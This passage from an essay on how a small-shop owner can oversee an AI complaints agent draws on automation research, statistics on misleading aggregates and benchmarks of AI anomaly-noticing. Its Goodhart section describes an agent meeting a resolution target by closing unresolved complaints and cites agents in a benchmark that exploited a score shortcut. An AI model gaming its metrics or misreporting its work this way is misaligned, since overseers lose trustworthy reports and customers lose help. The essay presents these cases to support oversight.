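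Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, found no such difference. Their 194 participants listed arguments about a familiar controversy, such as school uniforms, then researched it with either a search engine or a chatbot and listed arguments again. The search group added 2.58 new arguments on average and the chatbot group 2.77. On a scale of critical reasoning from 0 to 4, the groups scored 2.85 and 2.82. The chatbot group spent 479 seconds on the task, compared with 329 for the search group. The study was designed to detect a moderate effect, so it could have missed a small one, and most people already know the main arguments about school uniforms. In a much smaller experiment, *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), 20 students used both ChatGPT and Google, and their richer interactions with ChatGPT did not lead to better learning.

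Melumad and Yun's result rests on far more people, so reading summaries probably does make learning shallower, at least when people have little reason to try hard. The implications for the shop are less clear, because the participants studied assigned topics, whereas the owner found the courier pattern without being asked to look for anything. The evidence on that kind of discovery is weaker, consisting mainly of the gorilla study, which had 33 students, and anecdotes like Shneiderman's about the yellow lines.

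### Whether interfaces will disappear

People are already browsing less in some ways. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) followed web users through 2022 and 2023 and found that they searched significantly less after they started using language models. Slides on the research, with the same title, add that visits to the sites people used most held steady while visits to smaller sites fell. If chance discoveries tend to happen on unfamiliar sites, people may be making fewer of them.

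Thompson's claim that the ready-made interface is dead takes this trend to its limit. In 1997, Shneiderman expected the opposite. He told the audience that natural-language interaction had not been a success and pointed to database products that had already disappeared. He badly underestimated it. By mid-2025, ChatGPT alone had roughly 700 million weekly users, according to *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026).

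Conversation works well when people can say what they want. The owner could not have asked whether the refusals shared a courier, because it had not occurred to her that they might. A plain, sortable list of refusals showing the courier and both dates would be enough for her to notice if they did.

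## Losing track of a system one no longer operates

A sortable list of refusals will help the shop owner only if she still knows her shop well enough to notice when an entry looks odd. She gained that knowledge by answering complaints, which an agent now does. Pilots and power-plant operators went through a similar change decades ago, when autopilots and control computers took over much of their work. Since then, psychologists and engineers have studied how much such people know about the systems they watch and how well they cope when those systems fail.

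### Three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies pilots and other operators, defined situation awareness in 1988. The definition, which Endsley repeats in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, has three levels. At level 1 a person perceives what is around them, at level 2 they understand what it means, and at level 3 they can predict what will happen in the near future.

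The owner is at level 1 if she knows that the shop refused 12 refunds this week, one of them for a teapot that arrived cracked on 9 September. She reaches level 2 if she understands that this refusal was wrong because the agent counted from the order date. At level 3 she can foresee that when deliveries slow before Christmas, the agent will refuse more refunds that the shop owes. The Monday report gives her the number of refusals, which is a small part of level 1. It also gives her a false explanation, which leaves her worse off at level 2 than no explanation would, and at level 3 she expects another ordinary week.

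A supervisor has to keep track of both the task and the automation, which Endsley (2018) treats as separate kinds of awareness in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*. Awareness of the automation means knowing what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The owner could learn from an angry phone call that a customer didn't get his £42. She still wouldn't know that the agent was counting from the wrong date, so she might pay him and leave the error in place.

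In a review of airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, Endsley found that poor situation awareness was a major cause of 88% of those involving human error. That figure is probably too high, because investigators who know how a flight ended can nearly always find something the crew should have known.

Experiments allow a fairer test. The researcher stops a simulation at random moments, asks the participants what is happening, and compares their answers with the simulator's data. Endsley's version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, asks about all three levels. In the shop, someone could close the owner's laptop without warning and ask how many complaints are open, why the agent refused the last three refunds, and how many refunds she expects next week. She could then check her first answer against the table and use its dates to work out whether her second was right. She could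 check the third once that week was over.

This technique measures what people remember, which suits a pilot who has seconds to react. The owner has less need to remember the number of open complaints if she can look it up in ten seconds. She could fail the test on Wednesday and still run the shop competently, as long as she knew when to look.

### What happens when the automation stops

In 1995 Endsley and a colleague published an experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty people have in noticing a failure and taking over when automation has been doing the work. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and had different amounts of control over the decision. When the system failed, they had to decide without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control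 lost less awareness.

People may lose track of a system because they trust it and stop paying attention, because the automation takes away feedback they used to get, or because they process information more passively when they no longer have to act on it. The results pointed to passive processing as the most likely cause. When the owner decided refunds herself, she had to find the delivery date and count the days. Now she reads that 12 requests fell outside the policy, which she can understand without thinking about any date. A better screen could restore missing feedback, but someone who processes information passively can have every figure in view and still not take it in, so opening the complaints table might not be enough.

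Endsley and David Kaber then made a broader comparison. They divided a task into four jobs: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, by giving each job to a person, a computer or both. Their paper *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* describes how 30 students played a simple game. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students earned points for eliminating boxes before they arrived. There were always too many to catch, so the students needed a strategy.

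Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random, and the student had to work manually for a minute. The other two trials stopped three times for questions about the state of the game.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports the expected trade-off. While everything worked, people gained most from automation that carried out their choices. When the automation failed, people recovered worse if it had been doing that job for them. Recovery was worst at two levels of automation where people lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought these students were busy planning ahead and ignored what was happening at the time, including the failure.

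The results for awareness followed a different pattern. Students understood the state of the game better when the computer selected the option, alone or jointly with them, even under full automation. Kaber and Endsley's explanation is that choosing takes time away from looking. By the same reasoning, an agent that handles 120 complaints a week could improve the owner's understanding of her shop. But the students had no other task, and the boxes were on the screen in front of them. The owner is more likely to use the time she saves to deal with suppliers or be at home, with the complaints table closed.

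### Where an agent's summary belongs

Automation can also be described by the stage of thinking it replaces. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A hospital could use software to draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers the drug. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, so a doctor might accept a computer's diagnosis but choose the treatment without help.

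An agent that summarises records automates the stages of acquisition and analysis, because it picks entries out of the table and interprets them. If the owner asks which courier breaks more teapots and then chooses a courier herself, only those two stages are automated. Her complaints agent also decides on the refund, sends the payment or the refusal, and summarises its decisions the following Monday. By then she has no decision left to make, so she has little reason to think hard about the summary.

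A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. It counted later stages and higher levels within a stage as more automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so it ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no trend.

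| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore meant better routine work and worse recovery. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The result for awareness barely reached statistical significance, and the result for workload narrowly missed it. The measure of awareness was also partly circular, because it included errors such as following wrong advice from the automation as signs that people had lost track.

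The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that crossed from analysing information to selecting an action, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. On this evidence, the owner has more reason to worry about an agent that decides on refunds than about one that only answers her questions. But the recovery figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery.

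Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who run experiments in realistic control-room simulators, reject the whole approach. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. They present the results of those four alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, and most of the correlations were zero. Only one of the five experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery, and it found no effect. Among the nuclear operators, awareness rose as the researchers automated more of the operating procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning also mention several airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't fit a single scale.

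A zero in their table means an experiment found no statistically significant difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Their study was also unpublished at the time. But they are right that the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mostly from people who had practised a simple task for a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for work like that. The owner knows her customers and her crockery as an air traffic controller knows the local traffic, so she may cope better than the students did. An assistant she hires next year, who has never settled a complaint without the agent, would start much more like the students.

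### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Many of these experiments test ideas that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had set out earlier for chemical plants and similar industries. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with an engineer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to design a system that doesn't need them. The engineer automates whatever is easy to specify and leaves the rest to the operators, who have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, which is often the hardest part of the job.

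Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a nearly unchanging source of information for more than about half an hour, so plants need alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't follow a fast computer's decisions one by one. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, even though the plant may have bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. The owner is in the same position on Mondays, able to judge only that twelve refusals out of 120 seems acceptable.

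To take over, an operator must know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. It took them time to build up in their heads the predictions and decisions they expected to need. An operator who suddenly has to step in has had no chance to prepare this way.

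Taking over also requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After months of monitoring, the experienced operator may be a beginner again, and will have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would lack. The most reliable systems might then need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice. Endsley calls a similar problem the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable, its supervisors become less likely to know what they need to know when they have to step in.

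Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose engine was gradually failing. The autopilot used the rudder to correct for the lost power, so the pilots didn't notice until it could no longer compensate and the jet fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before they recovered. Something similar could happen in the shop if a supplier started packing teapots badly. The agent might send each customer a replacement and not count it as a refund, so the refund rate would stay steady until the shop ran out of teapots.

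Some of Bainbridge's remedies amount to keeping direct access. She endorsed a proposal to wire the main instruments directly to the plant and use computer displays for the finer detail, because operators who had learned to rely on computer displays would be in serious trouble if those failed in an emergency. She also wanted at least one permanently available source for each kind of information that operators couldn't work out from another. But she also cited a study in which people did worse with a computer's help than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

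### Raw signals in the cockpit

Airline pilots routinely use this kind of unmediated access. A modern airliner has a flight management system, a computer that calculates the aircraft's position and draws its route on a map. Pilots can compare the map with signals from radio beacons on the ground, which they call raw data. A needle in the cockpit points towards whichever beacon they have tuned, regardless of the route they typed into the computer, because the computer doesn't control the signal. Airlines train their crews to compare the needle with the map, and their procedures require it at set points in a flight.

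Endsley analyses a crash in which the pilots had such sources and lost track anyway. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, late and in darkness, when air traffic control offered its experienced crew a different runway. They accepted, which meant flying to a beacon called Rozo. The paper chart marked it as R, so they typed R into the computer. In the computer's database, R stood for another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, so the aircraft began turning left, away from Cali.

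The crew took more than a minute to notice, then several more to work out what the system had done. They turned back towards Cali but kept descending, and the aircraft hit a mountain. They knew their altitude, according to Endsley, but there is no sign that they knew how close the ground was. In her terms, they had perceived their altitude without comprehending what it meant. Their map showed the route from above, with no terrain.

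The paper charts on board could have corrected the computer's picture, but comparing the two was slow, and some places had different names on the chart and in the database. Endsley thinks people under time pressure tend to ignore a separate source, especially when a bright, convincing map is in front of them. She recommends putting everything on one display, including a check against reality. A single display is quicker to read, but it makes it harder to keep the check separate from the computer. If one system draws both the route and the check, a fault could affect both.

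A shop can avoid part of this conflict with little effort. If the agent's report uses the same order numbers as the complaints table, the owner can find the teapot row in seconds and read it in software the agent doesn't control. If the report refers only to "a customer with a damaged item", she has to search the table for his row, and on a busy Monday she probably won't.

### Differences between an autopilot and an agent

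*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) uses a coffee machine to explain the supervisor's job. Someone who sets a timer and goes to bed is out of the loop and sleeps well, but someone who has to make sure the machine works is on the loop and won't get much sleep. The person on the loop needs to know every state the machine goes through, when it should move to the next one and what might stop it. Immanuel Barshi, a NASA researcher and qualified airline pilot, says that airlines put tremendous effort into teaching pilots the same things about their autopilots.

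The owner is on the loop too, but nobody has trained her. An autopilot works in named modes, and the cockpit displays the current one, yet pilots still make mistakes with them. Korean Air Lines flight 007 was off course when a Soviet fighter shot it down in 1983. Barshi thinks it had probably strayed in part because its crew hadn't noticed that the autopilot was still following a compass heading instead of the planned route. An agent has no such list of modes, so when the owner's agent misapplied her rule, there was no "counting from the order date" mode for a screen to display.

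However, the owner can ask her agent in plain English what it is doing and why. Barshi wants automated systems to communicate their intentions, and an agent is far better equipped to do so than a 1983 autopilot. This would help only if she thought to ask and the agent explained the rule as it had actually applied it.

The owner also has much more time than a pilot. Bainbridge considered it safe to leave a shutdown to people if the process could wait several minutes while they worked out what was wrong, and concluded that people who aren't under time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". The owner can pay the customer £42 a week late and apologise, so the slow recoveries in the experiments, which took seconds, matter little to her.

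Noticing a failure matters more than recovering from it, but the experiments on recovery provide less evidence about noticing. In Kaber and Endsley's game, a failure returned control to the student. When the shop's agent misreads a date, it keeps answering complaints and sending reports, so one wrong refusal a week becomes ten after ten weeks. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, but an agent's failures are hard to see when its reports are equally fluent whether it is right or wrong.

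Drivers of partly automated cars resemble the owner more closely than pilots do, because most have no special training in supervision. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the research on these drivers as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Some found an unhealthy change in workload, while others found levels similar to those in manual driving. The effect of automation on attention therefore seems to vary.

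For office work, the argument still rests largely on analogy. *AI and the ironies of automation*, on a software practitioner's blog, applies Bainbridge's paper to people who monitor AI agents doing white-collar work. The parallel is plausible, and recent studies of AI users support parts of it. Workers in the Epoch AI survey of July 2026 often saved time on tasks that AI mostly did for them, which matches the gain in routine performance. Bainbridge also cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have had to think about its meaning, and wondered whether operators would learn less from a display that was too easy to read. Melumad and Yun's experiments, in which people learned less deeply from AI summaries than from web searches, fit that suspicion. But no one in the survey or the experiments was interrupted while an agent was working for them and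 asked what it was doing, so how much awareness the owner would lose, and how quickly, is still a guess.

### Keeping awareness and keeping skill

A person can have either awareness or skill without having the other. When the owner returns from a two-week holiday, she doesn't know what has happened in the shop, but she can still settle a complaint as well as ever. A new assistant who has spent the morning reading the complaints table knows what has happened but may not know how to calm a furious customer.

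Access to records can restore awareness. The owner could spend an hour in the table and learn which complaints are open, which refunds the agent has refused and which courier carried the parcels, much as control-room operators did before a shift. Unlike the pilots at Cali, she has time to do this. Her access to the table has to be in place before she needs it, since the agent itself may have failed. The 1995 experiment also suggests that she should read actively. If she scrolls through 12 rows that all say "outside return period", she may take in no more than she did from the report. She will find the teapot if she covers the agent's decision, counts the days herself and then looks at what it decided.

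Reading does much less for skill. Settling complaints involves judging whether a photograph shows damage from the post or from a dishwasher, and when to break a rule for a loyal customer. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on how well it worked, and that those who are taught it in a classroom without practice will understand little of it and not remember it. An owner who reads the agent's decisions is in a similar position, because she never finds out how a customer would have responded to her own.

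Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Failing that, they would need a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The shop could easily follow the first suggestion by having the owner answer every tenth complaint herself. She would handle 12 a week, hear back from real customers, and notice if teapots had started to arrive broken. Old complaints could serve as a simple simulator for the new assistant, who could decide each case before seeing what the shop did. Both arrangements depend on access to the records, but the owner and the assistant would get their practice from making the decisions.

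Some skills are not worth this trouble. Few people regret forgetting the commands of a line editor, and Maes had no wish to learn how to repair her car. Some people value a skill for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The owner's reason to stay in practice is more practical. She needs to be able to answer complaints if the agent breaks down in December, and she needs the same judgement to tell whether its decisions are good. Anyone can check a decision that depends on the number of days between two dates. But if the agent refuses a refund because the crack in a photograph "appears to be wear", the complete record, including the photograph, will help her only if she still knows what a teapot looks like when it has broken in the post.

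## What totals and averages hide

The owner's judgement about cracks matters when she looks at single complaints, but most of what she reads on Mondays is aggregates, which are figures computed from many records, such as totals, averages or rates. In the week of the teapot, the agent reported 12 refusals among 120 requests. The refusal rate would be 10% whichever 12 requests the agent had refused. Every refusal could have been justified, or the shop could have turned away 12 people with broken crockery.

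The argument for access rests partly on the premise that a reader cannot tell from a summary alone what it omits. For a single figure, this follows from arithmetic. If two sets of records, A and B, give the same figure, anything someone works out from that figure alone will also be the same for both. Neither a cleverer reader nor a second agent that condenses the first one's report can recover the difference without the records or another figure that differs between A and B.

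### Different data with the same statistics

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets that have the same averages but look very different on a graph. Each has 11 points with an x and a y value. In all four, x averages 9, y averages 7.50, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. The correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.816 in each. The first set is a loose cloud around the line, and the second is a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie on a straight line and one stray point tilts the fit. In the fourth, ten points share the same x value, so the eleventh determines the slope by itself.

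Suppose x is the number of days a parcel spent in transit and y is the refund in pounds. The owner might reasonably look for a faster courier if her records looked like the loose cloud, but if they looked like the fourth set, she would have one odd parcel and no evidence about couriers.

Nobody knows how Anscombe constructed his data, but *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (Matejka and Fitzmaurice, 2017) describes a program that can produce many such sets. The program starts with an existing data set and repeatedly moves one or more points slightly at random. It rejects any change that alters the averages, the spread or the correlation at two decimal places. It keeps the remaining changes if they bring the points closer to a target shape, and early on it also keeps some that don't, so that it doesn't get stuck. After 200,000 rounds, which take about ten minutes on a laptop, the points form the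 target shape and the statistics still match. One series starts from the "Datasaurus", a data set by Alberto Cairo whose points draw a dinosaur, and turns it into other pictures.

Reporting more statistics narrows the possibilities, but can still leave very different datasets that fit. Matejka and Fitzmaurice repeated the exercise with medians and other statistics that outliers barely affect. They also made six differently shaped distributions with identical box plots, even though people use box plots to show how data are spread. All these datasets are artificial, so they don't show how often summaries of real data mislead.

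### A rate that rises while the agent gets worse

Suppose the owner judges her agent by its resolution rate, the share of complaints it settles without her help. Some complaints are simple, such as one about a late parcel, and some are hard, such as a dispute over whether a crack is old. The shop receives 400 complaints in each of two quiet months.

| | Simple complaints resolved | Hard complaints resolved | All complaints resolved |
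|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 180 of 200 (90%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Month two | 306 of 360 (85%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 322 of 400 (80.5%) |

The overall rate rises by 10.5 points, although the agent resolves a smaller share of each kind of complaint. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after E. H. Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951.

The overall resolution rate can rise even when the agent gets worse at both simple and hard complaints, because the rate is an average weighted by the share of each. If *w* is the share of complaints that are simple, *s* the resolution rate for simple complaints and *h* the rate for hard ones, the overall rate is *w*·*s* + (1 − *w*)·*h*. In month one, that is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. In month two, *w* rises to 0.9, and the overall rate is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 40% = 80.5%. If half the complaints had still been simple, the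 month-two rate would have been 62.5%. The agent's poorer work therefore lowered the rate by 7.5 points, and the easier mix raised it by 18.

The 80.5% is still the right figure if the owner wants to know what share of the people who complained got help. If she is deciding whether to keep the agent's new instructions, she needs the two separate rates. She would also want to know why hard complaints fell from 200 to 40. The packaging may have improved, or customers may have given up on writing to a machine.

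*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) reports that Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data reverses within the subgroups, occurs frequently in real data sets, and that the same reversal often appears under several descriptions. But the paper's method searches for these reversals, so the result doesn't show how often the headline figures people rely on show a trend in the wrong direction.

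### Long waits and overlooked patients

An average can also stay the same while a few people fare much worse. Suppose all 120 customers wait two hours for a reply one week. The next week, 118 of them wait one hour and two wait 61 hours. The average is two hours both times. The median, which is the wait of the customer in the middle, improves from two hours to one. So does the 95th percentile, the wait that 95% of customers don't exceed. An owner who saw only these three figures would think the second week was better. She would notice the problem if she also saw the longest wait, but she would have to open the two customers' complaints to find the cause, which might be that both had attached a video the agent couldn't play.

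Average scores can also hide an AI agent's unreliability. In *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain in which some producers delivered poor goods. They asked 15 configurations of language models to identify those producers from the trading records. Each configuration had five attempts under each of four conditions. Most were too unreliable to work alone, even when their average scores looked acceptable, because their scores varied so much between attempts.

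Łabędzki and colleagues discount the mean score *m* by the coefficient of variation CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

utility = *m* · e^(−2.25 · CV^0.88)

Utility here is an agent's mean score with a penalty for inconsistency. An agent that scores 0.8 on every attempt has a utility of 0.8, while one that scores 1 on four attempts and 0 on the fifth has the same mean but a utility below 0.25. The best configuration, which used GPT-5.4, had a mean of 0.87 and a utility of 0.70. The size of the penalty is debatable, and newer models may well be more consistent. Still, a person who delegates a task once could get the attempt that scores 0.

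In medicine, a model can have a good average and still do poorly on an important group of patients. Imagine a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Of 1,000 test images that show one, 900 come from patients who already have a drainage tube in their chest, and 100 come from patients who have not yet been treated. The model detects 95% of the first group, perhaps because it has learned to recognise the tube, but only half of the second. Its overall detection rate of 90.5% hides how often it misses collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

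*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to the problem of data containing subsets of cases that nobody has recognised, usually because the labels are too coarse. For example, a label for "collapsed lung" would cover patients with and without a tube. The paper measured performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. It recommends adding the missing labels, having someone review the model's errors, or using an algorithm that groups similar images. The first two require a person who knows what the images mean.

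### The gorilla in the data

The three hypotheses in Yanai and Lercher's gorilla experiment concerned aggregates: two correlations and a difference between two averages. Students could calculate all three without plotting the data, which would have revealed the gorilla. Of the 19 students asked to test the hypotheses, 14 missed it, compared with 5 of the 14 who had no hypotheses.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* reanalysed these counts and found modest evidence that having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla. The data are about 5.9 times as likely if it does as if it has no effect, so someone who began undecided should end up about 86% confident that it does. The ratio drops to about 3 if the analysis allows that a hypothesis might instead help people see the gorilla. The comparison seems to leave out students who gave up early.

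Felin and colleagues also objected that the experiment works like a magician's trick, in which the experimenters hide something and then distract people from it. Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that distraction was exactly what they wanted to test, and that the gorilla only showed whether a student had plotted the data. This reply is fair, but it narrows the finding. The experiment then measures whether people who have a question to answer go on to look at the data, and gives little evidence of whether they would make a discovery if they did.

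### Whether AI models notice

An agent can draw a hundred graphs in the time a student needs for one, but it can miss what they show. The blog post *Your AI can't see gorillas* (February 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given data that forms a gorilla when plotted, with an open question and no hypotheses. Both models plotted the points, reported averages and discussed correlations, but neither noticed anything odd. When the blogger uploaded a picture of the graph, both remarked on a strange pattern, but neither recognised the gorilla.

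Models have improved a lot since then. The software company Posit runs a test called bluffbench, in which models interpret graphs that contradict expectations. In one graph, the circumference of fir trees rises with their height and then falls. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (2026) reports that the leading score rose from 9% in March 2025 to 73% in June 2026.

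Posit (2026) then built a harder version. The agent works through an ordinary data analysis session and draws a graph with a subtle flaw, such as readings from a stuck sensor or a few values in the wrong units. It gets a full point for mentioning the flaw unasked and half a point for mentioning it when the user asks what the graph shows. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Posit thinks only an attentive analyst would do well on this test. The models usually caught slightly more obvious flaws, so they probably failed to see the subtle ones rather than seeing them and keeping quiet. Some models drew a fitted line, a kind of aggregate, over the data points without being asked, and they were then much less likely to notice the flaw.

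Asking directly works better for some questions than for others. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in public data tables and asked six models about them. The models correctly answered 83.8% of the questions about faulty data, such as which label stood for a missing value. They correctly answered only 41.9% of the questions about how one column affected another, such as which measurement had its best results at a middle value. The owner's question about couriers and broken teapots is closer to the second kind.

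Agents may also not explore data unless told to. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that agents that build machine-learning models never explored their data unprompted in ordinary runs. Many had instructions not to, so their designers were partly at fault. But when an agent called AIDE was given a deliberately misleading exploration of the data, it acknowledged the exploration in only 21% of cases and let it affect its choice of data columns in 5%.

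The newest test, *Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), put four agents, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, in a simulated house and gave them 24 requests in a row, such as finding the owner's keys. Meanwhile, a danger grew in the background, such as a puddle spreading towards a power strip. The agents warned the owner only once in 60 episodes. When shown the same scenes in order with no task to do, every agent pointed out that the danger was growing, so they were able to recognise it.

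Rahman and colleagues then added a sentence asking the agents to mention any pattern or anything unusual. GPT-6.1 Sol then mentioned a helpful regularity, such as an arrow that pointed to the right room, in 53% of episodes, up from 7%. But all four agents also reported more patterns that didn't exist. In episodes where the researchers had switched the patterns off, Claude Opus 5.5 reported false ones 79% of the time, up from 33%. Warnings about the danger stayed rare. The test used a house rather than a complaints table, but an owner who asks for "anything unusual" should expect a similar mix of real and imaginary patterns, and she would need the rows to tell them apart.

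Splitting the work between two agents might help. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases that combined a lung nodule with an unrelated, life-threatening finding. Four models asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule mentioned the other finding in 8% to 53% of cases. When asked for everything significant, they mentioned it in nearly all. In a trial with 24 cases, a separate model given open-ended instructions supplied every finding that had been left out. Shin mostly used older or smaller models. The shop could cheaply do the same by having one agent write the Monday report and another read the complaints without a fixed question.

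### When a figure becomes a target

The resolution rate was useful to the owner because an agent that treats customers well normally resolves more complaints. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities of this kind tend to break down once someone uses them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later, shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

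Suppose the owner tells the agent to keep its resolution rate above 80%. The shop software counts a complaint as resolved if the agent closes it and the customer doesn't reopen it within a week. In a month like the first one, the agent settles 280 of 400 complaints. It can reach the target without giving any customer more help, by closing another 42 complaints from customers who have stopped replying. The reported rate is then 322 of 400, or 80.5%, the same as before.

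This can happen without the agent intending it. The owner might try two sets of instructions for a month each and keep the one with the higher rate. If one set happens to make the agent close conversations sooner, she will choose it and believe service has improved. The more versions she tries, the more likely she is to end up with one that is good at raising the figure.

A breakdown can still mislead her if the agent decides which complaints are hard. Suppose that in month one it relabels 20 simple complaints as hard, 12 of which it had resolved. The rate for simple complaints rises from 90% to 93% (168 of 180), and the rate for hard ones rises from 50% to 51% (112 of 220), even though the total number resolved is still 280.

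Agents do exploit scores in practice. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark in which agents running machine-learning experiments used an optional shortcut that raised their public score but failed on hidden test data. A figure can also mislead when no agent is trying to raise it. *Agon* (2026), an account of an automated research system by its developers, describes a trained robot controller that never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes. Every episode reported normal completion, and the system detected no problem. A count of completions would have shown a perfect record. Similarly, the light at Three Mile Island accurately showed that a command to close a valve had been sent, but the valve was still open.

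The owner could add a figure that is harder for the agent to influence, such as the share of complaining customers who order again. Refunding everyone would raise that share too, so she would want to see the refund total next to it. She could check more directly whether "resolved" still means what she thinks it means by reading a random sample of closed complaints.

### What totals are good for

People still need totals and averages because they can't think about a large dataset without them. Reading a million rows at two seconds each would take about 556 hours, or 14 working weeks, and the reader would remember very little.

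Individual rows can mislead too. One furious message about a smashed dinner service can shape the owner's view of a courier for months, even if that courier breaks less than the other. The teapot row shows that the agent made a mistake, but she has to count such mistakes to learn whether they happen once a year or ten times a week.

Some patterns can't be seen in any single record. If a supplier's packing gets worse and the share of teapots that break rises from 2% to 3%, each broken teapot still looks like any other. A shop that sells 100 teapots a month would see three breakages instead of two, which is too small a difference to suggest a problem. The supplier, who ships 10,000, would see 300 instead of 200, and chance would almost never produce a rise that large.

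Agents also benefit from aggregates. When Jia and colleagues gave their models precomputed summaries and fitted effects, accuracy on the difficult questions about columns rose from 41.9% to 68.0%. Autodesk's page for *Same Stats, Different Graphs* quotes Anscombe's advice to "make both calculations and graphs" and study both.

### When a breakdown is enough

A breakdown gives the same figure separately for each group. With one, the owner would have seen in seconds that the agent's resolution rate had fallen for both simple and hard complaints, without opening any of the 800. A breakdown works only if she knows which grouping matters and the table has a column for it that the agent doesn't control.

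The groups also have to be large enough. Month two had only 40 hard complaints, so the drop from 50% to 40% could easily be bad luck. If the agent's ability hadn't changed, a gap at least that wide would turn up about one time in four. Splitting the 40 by courier and product as well would leave groups of three or four complaints, and she may as well read groups that small.

A breakdown can't reveal a cause that no column records. Hospitals usually check a model's performance by age, sex or other recorded attributes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by properties of the image signal, which clinical logs don't record. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have. The same problem arises with the two customers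 who waited 61 hours. The shop's table has no column for whether a message came with a video, so somebody has to open the messages to find out.

Decisions about one person also require that person's record. Neither an overall refusal rate of 10% nor the refusal rate for teapots helps anyone decide whether the shop owes a particular man £42.

Sorting the 12 refusals by reason, the most obvious breakdown, would not have revealed the teapot mistake. The owner would have found "outside return period" 12 times, because the agent filled in that column. To find the mistake, she needs to count the refusals where the customer complained within 30 days of delivery, which should be zero. Her software can compute that count from the delivery date and the date of the customer's message, neither of which the agent wrote. But she would hardly think to ask for it until she had read a row like the teapot's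 and seen what went wrong. After that, she can put the count on her dashboard and check for this particular mistake every week.

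## How agents' reports compare with their logs

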